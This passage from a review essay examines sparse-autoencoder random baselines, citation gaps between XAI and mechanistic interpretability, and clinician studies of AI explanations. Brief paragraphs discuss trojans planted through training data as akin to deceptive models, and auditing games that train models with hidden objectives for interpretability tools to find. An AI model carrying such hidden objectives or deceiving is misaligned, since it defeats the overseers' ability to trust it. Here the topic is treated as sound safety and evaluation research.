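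The soft-frozen version, which does best overall, is less random than its name suggests because it can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also free to learn, and the interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. But raising the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves less room for learning, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. These results suggest that SAEs can score well on these benchmarks after learning very little, but they don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

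The number of features partly explains the probing result. The SAEs have 73,728 features, and the test picks the one that best matches a concept. With so many to choose from, some will match by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and added up about 20 of them for each data point. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's advantage did not carry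 over to real language models, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

### How SAE researchers have responded

The critics are SAE researchers, and several have designed new kinds of SAE. Both groups present their results as criticism of the scores rather than of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues propose their handicapped SAEs as a minimum that any new design should clearly beat.

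Heap and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They reply that board games differ from language, where useful concepts tend to be rare and the sparse structure of the text may already match its meaning. That is plausible, but the chess study also had the advantage that researchers can check a feature against the actual position of the pieces, which is a much stricter test than whether a language model can describe the feature.

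In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the random baselines as one reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction. They instead test whether a feature that is active on a sentence stays active when the sentence is paraphrased. For rare features in GPT-2, the chance of this fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as the number of features allowed per input rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. Changing the training objective recovered almost 9 percentage points. A test like this might expose the one-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random models, since a paraphrase often replaces the word. But some features of trained models are also meant to track particular words, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless.

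### Who ran the test, and when

| Method | First papers | Test against randomness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps for image classifiers | 2013 | 2018 | 5 years |
| Probes for language models | 2016 | 2018 and 2019 | 2–3 years |
| SAEs, on random transformers | December 2022 | January 2025 | 2 years |
| SAEs, with frozen parts | December 2022 | 2026 | over 3 years |

By this count, SAE researchers were quicker than XAI researchers had been to check their explanations against untrained models, and quicker still if one includes the one-layer test from 2023. But XAI researchers had to invent the test, which had already been available for four years when the first SAE results appeared.

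Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as the source of the idea they extend, but they don't cite Hewitt and Liang. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues but neither of the older papers, although their title begins with the same three words as the title of Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper. The references don't show whether they took the phrase from that paper or from general use.

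The saliency test influenced SAE research more than the later objections to it did. Neither SAE paper cites Yona and Greenfeld or Binder and colleagues, who had pointed out that a random network can preserve real structure in its input, so similar explanations before and after randomization don't always indicate a fault. Heap and colleagues raise the same possibility for language models and had to work it out with their own toy models.

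## Why ideas were slow to move between the communities

The table below compares the eight cases. Its last column uses the four relations defined at the start: independent reinvention, use without credit, renaming and acknowledged extension.

| Method | Earlier work | Later work | Does the later work cite it? | People in common | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | TCAV (2017) | Language model steering (2022–2023) | Only Zou and colleagues, in a list | Two TCAV authors co-wrote the paper on inference-time intervention | Extension of older vector arithmetic; no proven link to TCAV |
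| Difference of means | Haufe and colleagues (2014), Pattern-CAV (2022) | Marks and Tegmark (2023) | No | None known | Probably independent reinvention |
| Removing a concept | Gender debiasing (2016), INLP (2020) | LEACE (2023), Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Yes | Ravfogel co-wrote INLP and LEACE | Acknowledged extension |
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues (2020) | ROME (2022), attribution patching (2023) | Yes | Belinkov co-wrote the 2020 study and ROME | Acknowledged extension |
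| Feature visualization | Erhan and colleagues (2009) | Olah and colleagues (2017) | Yes | Olah had worked on the method since 2015 | Acknowledged extension |
| Interpretable design | Concept bottlenecks (2020) | Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | No | None among the authors | None of the four, because the designs differ |
| Concept dictionaries | Sparse coding (from 1996); ACE, ICE and CRAFT (2019–2022) | SAEs (2023) | Sparse coding yes, the XAI methods apparently not | Olshausen and Wattenberg commented on Anthropic's draft | Extension of sparse coding; no proven link to XAI |
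| Random baselines | Adebayo and colleagues (2018), Hewitt and Liang (2019) | Heap and colleagues (2025), Korznikov and colleagues (2026) | Heap cites Adebayo; Korznikov cites neither | None known | Extension by Heap; unclear for Korznikov |

Independent reinvention is the most likely explanation in only one of the eight cases, and the evidence for it is just a missing reference. In three others, the later researchers gave full credit. The cases were chosen for their similar methods, so they can't show how often reinvention happens, but they can help test the usual explanations for why ideas moved slowly. A good explanation should account for both the missing citations and those present.

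### Publishing on forums

Mechanistic interpretability researchers published mostly outside academic venues until mid-2023, partly for convenience and partly because of safety concerns. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe members of the AI alignment community who argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Others in the community wanted more contact with academics.

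Academics missed work posted on the forums. Many NLP researchers didn't know that a second community was growing outside the usual venues, and the mechanistic researchers may have mistaken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Anyone who relies on academic databases can still miss this kind of work. *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for research on how models work, organized about 13,000 studies into a searchable graph, but had to collect some research blogs separately because the databases don't index them.

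Forums are a weaker explanation for why mechanistic researchers missed academic work, since forum authors can read conference papers, most of which are free online. Some informal publications in the table also cite earlier work more fully than the conference papers do, which we would not expect if informal publishing caused poor referencing. The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 are a fair comparison. Bricken and colleagues published theirs on Anthropic's own site and discussed three earlier studies of sparse codes for language, while Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR, cited only one of the three. Nanda's informal article on attribution patching also discusses older gradient methods at length, whereas the 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers, which appeared at ICML, cites no work on concept bottlenecks.

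### New names, short reading lists and little reading

Different vocabularies make earlier work harder to find. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers, starting with a search for at least two of about 20 keywords in the title or abstract. The TCAV paper would qualify by its title alone, because it contains "interpretability" and "feature attribution". The title *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* contains none of the keywords. A search for "steering" would have been just as unlikely to find the TCAV paper.

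But sharing a term didn't determine whether one community cited the other. Olah and colleagues called their method "feature visualization" and still credited the 2009 paper on "activation maximization". The SAE papers of 2023 didn't cite CRAFT, even though its developers described it as learning a "dictionary", the same word that SAE researchers use.

Reading lists may also have slowed the spread of ideas. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their coverage of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Consistent with this, Nanda's guide for newcomers credited activation patching to a paper from 2022. But Nanda cited the 2020 study elsewhere, and the 2022 paper cited it too. The guide could mislead newcomers, but it doesn't explain the gaps in papers by experienced researchers.

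The age of the earlier work doesn't predict those gaps well either. Later researchers cited feature visualization work from 2009 and debiasing work from 2016, but missed CRAFT and Pattern-CAV, both from 2022. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) mentions an earlier finding that most of the work NLP papers cite is no more than five years old. But even a guide written in 2022 that covered only the previous five years could have included TCAV, the early probes and the first patching studies.

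Stephen Casper blamed a habit of reading too little. In 2023 he wrote that he had often heard people in AI safety advise junior researchers to start on projects rather than spend much time on the literature. He agreed that nothing can replace experience with projects, but thought this advice would leave researchers with blind spots. His account is credible because he worked in the community, but it is one person's testimony. We can't use the table to test it, because nobody recorded what each researcher had read. But inexperience is unlikely to explain the papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, or the one that Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, co-wrote.

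### Distrust of saliency maps and the move from images to text

Casper had also heard colleagues divide the field into "mechanistic" and, somewhat dismissively, "traditional" interpretability. Researchers who had good reasons to distrust saliency maps could easily have extended that distrust to all of XAI. That would have been a mistake, because TCAV and concept bottlenecks were alternatives to saliency maps, and XAI researchers had designed the tests that saliency maps failed.

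The citations don't support distrust as the main cause, though. If it had been, the gradient methods behind saliency maps should have been the first to disappear from the references, but Nanda discussed them openly and adapted them. Barez and colleagues still exclude attribution to inputs from mechanistic analysis in their 2026 review, but for the technical reason that such methods don't examine the computation inside the model. They add that non-mechanistic methods can still help with mechanistic work.

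The move from images to text fits the table better. Most of the XAI work that later researchers overlooked was about images: TCAV, Pattern-CAV, ACE, ICE, CRAFT and concept bottlenecks. Work on language, such as INLP, the first patching studies and the sparse codes for word senses, was overlooked less. Feature visualization, an image method, got full credit, but from people who were still working on images.

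In 2021, mechanistic researchers took circuit analysis from computer vision, where it was new, to language, where others had been pursuing similar goals for years. They hadn't been trained in the language literature, and the XAI work on images became less obviously relevant to them after the move. The vision and language literatures were already far apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, among papers at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020, more than three times as many cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences.

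Heap and colleagues are one exception, because they study language models but cite the randomization test for image classifiers and not the control tasks for language model probes. And if the change of subject were the whole explanation, NLP researchers should have had little reason to complain.

### The complaints of NLP researchers

Some researchers complained that mechanistic work overlooked or repeated earlier research, mostly on social media and mostly in 2023, when mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, who had co-written the 2020 patching study, said that the representation engineering paper by Zou and colleagues was important but failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this work included direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of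 year "when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote of people who study language models without engaging with the NLP literature, and others said that particular results were not new.

Short posts like these are good evidence of frustration but weak evidence about any given paper. Belinkov's complaint is the most useful because it is about a specific paper. Zou and colleagues had also overlooked how close TCAV was to their approach, so the gaps involved work on images as well as language.

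Belinkov also invited mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP venues, and the BlackboxNLP workshop, which he helped found, held a panel on the subject in December 2023. Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialized NLP venues. One deterrent was the Association for Computational Linguistics' preprint policy, which has since changed.

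The neglected research was not obscure within NLP. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers, which included papers published at two major NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, as well as the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. Interpretability and analysis papers got more citations from outside their own area than from inside it. They also lay on the shortest citation paths between other papers more often than papers from any other area except large language models. In a survey of 138 people in NLP, 60% of those who didn't work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas. Mosbach and colleagues used an imperfect classifier to assign most papers to an area, but they checked their findings on papers whose area they knew.

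### Training, money and co-authors

New mechanistic interpretability researchers often entered the field through different institutions from NLP researchers. Since 2021, many from outside machine learning have come through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme for AI safety research. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at several elite universities discuss it over free meals. A newcomer could therefore find a supervisor, funding and an audience without meeting anyone who would recommend an NLP paper.

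The table offers some support for this explanation. In all three cases with full credit, one of the later authors had already worked on the method: Ravfogel on concept removal, Belinkov on patching and Olah on feature visualization. Where the connection was weaker, such as comments on a draft, credit was partial or missing. Martin Wattenberg commented on the Anthropic SAE paper, but its discussion of related work doesn't mention the XAI methods that grew out of TCAV, which he had helped develop.

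That is a small sample, and the causation could run the other way, because researchers who already know a literature are more likely to recruit co-authors from it. Still, a co-author can correct a reference list directly, while someone who comments on a draft may be asked only about the experiments. Shared authorship has also become more common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Wattenberg, Casper, Atticus Geiger and David Bau alongside Nanda and researchers from Anthropic. The problem persisted in 2026, when Korznikov and colleagues published their random baselines without citing either of the original tests.

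### Casper's charge of reinvention

Casper's remarks on reading were part of a longer argument from 2023 that AI safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. He described their interpretability work as coming from a small number of places, with close personal ties and a shared forum. In a survey of the whole field that he had co-written in 2022, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four relied substantially on work from the safety community. Besides superposition and entanglement, his examples included:

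- *Program synthesis.* To explain a network as an algorithm, somebody has to come up with the algorithm. Computer scientists already study how to generate programs automatically from examples of what they should do, and Casper thought mechanistic researchers should use this work instead of finding algorithms by hand.
- *Trojans.* These are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. Casper considered finding them almost the same technical problem as finding a model that has learned to deceive.
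- *Contrast-consistent search.* This method trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements without saying which is true. Casper wanted its name and references to make clear that it was a kind of probing.
- *Softmax linear units.* Casper pointed out that making the neurons in a layer compete was an old idea, and that the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

The examples vary in strength. The first is mainly advice about what to read, since the mechanistic researchers hadn't claimed to invent program synthesis. One reader called the word "reinvention" far too strong, and another noted that mechanistic researchers had already discussed the comparison with reverse engineering software. The point about trojans also drew the reasonable objection that a trojan makes a model behave very differently when a particular cue appears, while deception depends on the model's reasoning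 and may not produce such a clear change. Casper described his own points about contrast-consistent search as nitpicks. The softmax linear units example is more specific because it names an earlier technique, though AlexNet used competition between neurons to improve accuracy rather than to make them readable.

Other readers defended reinvention. Some thought it normal for an idea to have parallel names, as in the dispute over entanglement. Another argued that a new description of an old idea can be a shortcut, because nobody can work out all the consequences of what they know. This reader also argued that people learn more from working out a method than from being given the result. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive, but saw no sign that it had been in these cases. Several readers agreed with him, and some had seen the same insularity in AI safety research on causality and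 on learning human values.

The most informative exchange was about *causal scrubbing*, which tests a hypothesis about what a network's parts compute. Suppose an analyst believes that one activation stores only whether a sentence contains the word "not". If so, the network should work just as well when that activation comes from any other sentence, as long as both sentences contain "not" or both lack it. The analyst swaps in activations from such sentences at random and measures how much worse the network performs. If performance falls sharply, the activation must store something else that matters.

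Causal scrubbing closely resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, which also copy activations between inputs to test a proposed algorithm. A reader suggested that it might be another case of rediscovery. One of its developers replied that they had known Geiger's work well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite Geiger in the forum post and hoped to correct this in a later paper.

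Anyone judging by the references alone would probably have mistaken this for independent reinvention. The other missing citations in the table, including those of Marks and Tegmark, could be misleading in the same way. The exchange also shows that a forum can partly serve as peer review, since a reader noticed the missing citation and got a public answer.

### How often scientists rediscover things

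Rediscovery is common in other fields, so this case may not need a special explanation. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *multiples* for discoveries that two or more scientists make independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) counts both simultaneous discoveries and those in which a scientist unknowingly repeats work from years before. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton believed there were thousands. He noted that, over centuries, scholars had also repeatedly rediscovered the idea that multiples occur.

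Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Multiples become likely when the necessary knowledge and tools are widely available and many people work on the same problem. This describes concept vectors well, since subtracting one average from another is among the simplest things researchers can do once they can record a network's activations. By Merton's standard, it is surprising that the table contains only one probable case of independent reinvention.

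Merton also argued that not all duplication is waste. A discovery can go unnoticed after it is published, and each repetition gives researchers another chance to notice it. Suppose each publication has a 20% chance of reaching the researchers who need it. Three independent publications raise the chance that at least one does to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The difference between a filter and a pattern appeared in brain imaging in 2014, in XAI in 2022 and in research on language models in 2023. The repetition also makes the result more credible, although Merton warned that scientists sometimes arrive independently at the same error.

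Merton's defence of duplication applies best to hard problems, where nobody knows how many people have to try before one succeeds. He allowed that duplication may be wasteful when a problem is routine and anyone who works on it seriously will solve it. Inventing the first random baseline took some insight, but adapting one to a new method is closer to routine work, so his argument is less of an excuse for researchers who start from scratch.

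### What the counts of papers measure

Measuring how isolated the communities are would give better evidence than eight selected cases. The closest large study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

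Other results in the study make the divide look less severe. More than half of these authors counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a clearer sign of separation.

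The study provides little evidence about XAI and mechanistic interpretability. Roytburg and Miller don't measure the distance between transparency research in AI ethics and interpretability research in AI safety, though they treat the two as counterparts. They also leave out preprints and forum posts, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. They count co-authors rather than citations, so a researcher who reads and cites the other side but never writes with it would look completely isolated.

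Jacovi counted citations, but mainly between the academic fields within XAI. The keywords include "interpretability" but not "mechanistic", and the collection ends in December 2022, before most mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences. The collection does show that XAI was divided into communities that seldom shared venues. XAI papers in medicine cited those in computer science much more often than the reverse, and computer scientists cited psychologists more often than psychologists cited them.

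Jacovi also found that researchers who cite another field tend to cite a narrower range of its papers, which helps to explain the table. In the most extreme case, a single paper, "Accountable Algorithms", received 44.4% of all citations from XAI papers in computer science to law papers. Researchers can similarly cite a well-known method from another community without citing the criticism that followed it. Heap and colleagues cited the well-known 2018 test of saliency maps but not the later papers that found fault with it, and Karvonen and Marks cited the main methods for removing gender bias but not the 2019 warning about what those methods leave behind.

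The two literatures also differ greatly in size. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications on explainable artificial intelligence for 2024 in the Web of Science database, up from 934 for 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues for 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 for 2024. The two counts use different sources and search methods, so their ratio means little. But nobody can keep up with nearly 2,000 papers a year, and a few dozen papers are easy to overlook.

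No one appears to have published a count of citations between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. A useful count would have to include forum posts and company websites, and assign papers to communities by who wrote them, because the methods are now too similar to tell the two apart. The graph behind *Mechanist* covers some of the blogs and could be a starting point, but it sorts studies by what they examine, in which setting and with which method, rather than by who wrote them.

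## What was lost: testing with users and domain experts

Researchers in medicine and engineering learned from experiments with professionals that an explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who reads it. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish *causal validity* from *causability*. An explanation has causal validity if the feature it highlights influences the model's prediction, which a researcher can check by covering that feature. It has causability if it helps a pathologist reach a useful, clinically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the edge of a slide may be causally valid, since a model can rely on such artefacts, but a pathologist learns nothing about the tissue from it. The pathologist should at least see it as a reason to distrust the prediction, but a large experiment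 suggests that clinicians miss such warnings.

### Heatmaps from accurate and biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure. They used chest X-rays and an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A random half also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had relied on. Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them.

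The researchers had also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps correctly highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them regain it. The explanation was causally valid, but a clinician had to work out that a highlighted collarbone meant the model was responding to age.

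Other studies found little or no benefit even when nobody had tampered with the model. *SmoothGrad* is a saliency method that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that tested SmoothGrad with 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The three conditions came in sequence, so some of the improvement might have come from looking at the scans again.

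*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

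The wider evidence is just as mixed, so nobody can assume that explanations help without testing them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave heatmaps to factory workers inspecting products and to radiologists inspecting chest X-rays, and their performance improved.

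### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, so radiologists don't have to interpret a highlighted bone. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others got GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above those who worked alone and 7.2 points above those who saw a bare diagnosis.

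Part of this advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the advice was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this also excluded cases where the support made the most difference.

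The list of diagnoses had the most worrying effect, although it resembles the way doctors usually reason. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. When shown a diagnosis alone, radiologists followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time.

Citations may have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case:

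| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopts the correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: resists the wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Suppose the model is right and the physician wrong in 100 cases, and the reverse is true in another 100. With citations, the physicians correct 77 of their mistakes instead of 34, but they also abandon 65 right answers instead of 8. If the citations cause the difference, they prevent 43 errors and add 57. They would improve overall accuracy only if the first kind of case were at least about a third more common than the second.

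A study that reports only average accuracy, or only trust, can miss this. Trust should rise when the advice is right and fall when it is wrong. In two studies covered by the scoping review, explanations of incorrect advice did make clinicians trust the AI less. The reader's expertise also matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin diseases in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes, while experienced physicians were better at resisting those mistakes.

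### How rarely researchers run such tests

Most researchers who develop explanation methods don't test them on people. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of these, 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test *faithfulness*, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does, but only 11% included user studies. The percentages are approximate because a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

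Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) put an even lower figure in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a paper can include a user study without testing whether its explanations help people understand the model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four (11.8%) had evaluated explanations with a user study, while 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge. The same share did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and an equal share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Still, about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and earlier research found that practitioners can be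 enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

These figures cover all of explainability, and only 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, so the shortage of user studies extends beyond that community. The count left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Mechanistic researchers who had read every XAI paper at the big machine learning conferences would still have seen few experiments like the University of Michigan's.

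### The first user studies of mechanistic tools

Sharkey and colleagues listed several questions about users as open problems in January 2025, including how to make complex mechanisms understandable to non-experts and how to help people calibrate their trust. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues concluded in *PatchLens* (2026) that almost all evidence on how users read interpretability results still comes from outside the mechanistic field. The human studies of feature visualization are an exception, but their participants predicted what activates a neuron rather than making a practical decision.

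In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested persona vectors with lay people. Participants wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. One group saw a chart of how far the model's activations for their instructions lay along the vectors for traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The other group used an ordinary interface.

The chart significantly increased trust in the chatbot but did not change how people revised their instructions. This resembles the first dermatology study, which found increased confidence but not accuracy. Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but the researchers measured this against the model's activations. If persona vectors predict the chatbot's behavior poorly, participants who disagreed with them may have been right.

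PatchLens is a web page that lets people do activation patching without programming. For example, a user can drag an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The page also has the *logit lens*, which translates each layer's activation into the words it comes closest to.

Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens. One gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:", and found "steward" ranked highly in some intermediate layers. The student was unsure how to draw firm general conclusions about the model from this. Others raised the standard objection to probes on their own, that the model might not be using what the lens showed, and wanted to intervene to find out.

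In the main study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or an established teaching tool. The comparison of what they learned was inconclusive. PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. This is useful evidence about teaching, but neither study tested whether a mechanistic explanation helps anyone catch a model's mistake.

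### Whether clinical studies are the right test

Mechanistic researchers can reply that they never set out to help clinicians. Barez and colleagues say the work is meant to evaluate, predict and control a model's behaviour. A steering vector that makes a model less sycophantic works whether or not a radiologist understands it, and a study of how induction heads form may not need a user. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. The interpretability researcher David Bau goes further and defends curiosity as a guide, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful.

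This is a good reason not to demand clinical trials of every SAE, but a weaker reason not to test on people, because safety researchers, developers and auditors also read explanations and act on them. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which machine learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for purposes the methods did not support. An auditor reviewing a list of features before approving a model is in much the same position as the clinicians in the University of Michigan's experiment, who saw accurate evidence of a bias but missed what it meant.

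Safety researchers have a test that suits their purpose better, the *auditing game*. They train a model to have a hidden objective or secret knowledge, then measure how much an interpretability tool helps an investigator find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar measure, comparing an AI agent that has a tool with one that doesn't. It notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. When the investigator is an AI agent, the results also don't show whether a human auditor would interpret the tool's output correctly.

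### Calls for actionable interpretability

Some mechanistic researchers now want their work to be judged partly on its usefulness. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines work as *actionable* if its insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. It grades work on how precisely the action is specified and how well the results have been tested. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. The co-authors include Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach, who had documented the field's divisions.

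Orgad and colleagues set standards that depend on who will act on the results. If a developer will use a method to change a model, it should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, as well as other interpretability methods. If a clinician will use an explanation, researchers should test whether it improves the clinician's decisions, speed or reliance on the model, usually with human subjects. Orgad and colleagues cite Arun and colleagues' tests of saliency maps on chest X-rays, so some experience from medicine has reached this literature.

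Putting this into practice is harder. In 2025, ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability, and 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who objected that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. They don't ask every exploratory study to have an immediate use.

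### Sparse autoencoders in radiology and pathology

Medical researchers have been adopting SAEs. In *MedSAE* (2025), Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues trained them on a model that links chest X-rays to written reports, and found the SAE's neurons easier to interpret than the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues showed that ten SAE features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to a language model for radiology, and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) applies them to the grading of prostate cancer.

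In both *MedSAE* and the study by Wesp and colleagues, an AI model named the features. Automated descriptions deserve caution because they scored about as well on a large language model with random weights as on a trained one. Some pathology researchers have used stronger checks. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes earlier work in which pathologists interpreted SAE features and used them to audit and steer the tissue-image model Virchow2. The benchmark itself uses gene data and looks for SAE units that follow particular cell types, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a unit means.

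### Describing tissue with a few concepts or with all of them

A study from September 2026 combined a concept dictionary with a random baseline and a check by an expert. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, wanted to describe in words which tissue features a classifier uses to tell two groups of cancer patients apart. A microscope slide is so large that the classifier divides it into thousands of tiles and combines their activations into a weighted average. Their method, SCOPE, then works as follows:

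1. It takes a fixed list of 989 terms, such as "necrosis", collected from the captions of teaching material. A model trained on images and text gives each term a vector in the same space as the slides.
2. It rewrites the slide's activation as a sum of about 25 of these vectors, in positive amounts.
3. It uses the classifier's weights to compute how much each term contributed to the prediction.
4. It combines the results for all slides, and a language model turns them into a short description.

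The list replaces the dictionary that an SAE would have to learn. Its directions have names from the start, whereas somebody has to label an SAE's directions afterwards.

The older approach, *dense attribution*, scores every term by its similarity to the image. Suppose "calcification" has the vector (1, 0), "necrosis" has (0.8, 0.6), and a tile shows only calcification, so its activation is (1, 0). Dense attribution gives calcification a score of 1 and necrosis 0.8, although the tile shows no necrosis. Sparse attribution rebuilds the activation from as few terms as possible. Calcification alone reproduces it exactly, so necrosis gets 0. With 989 terms, dense attribution produces many such false scores.

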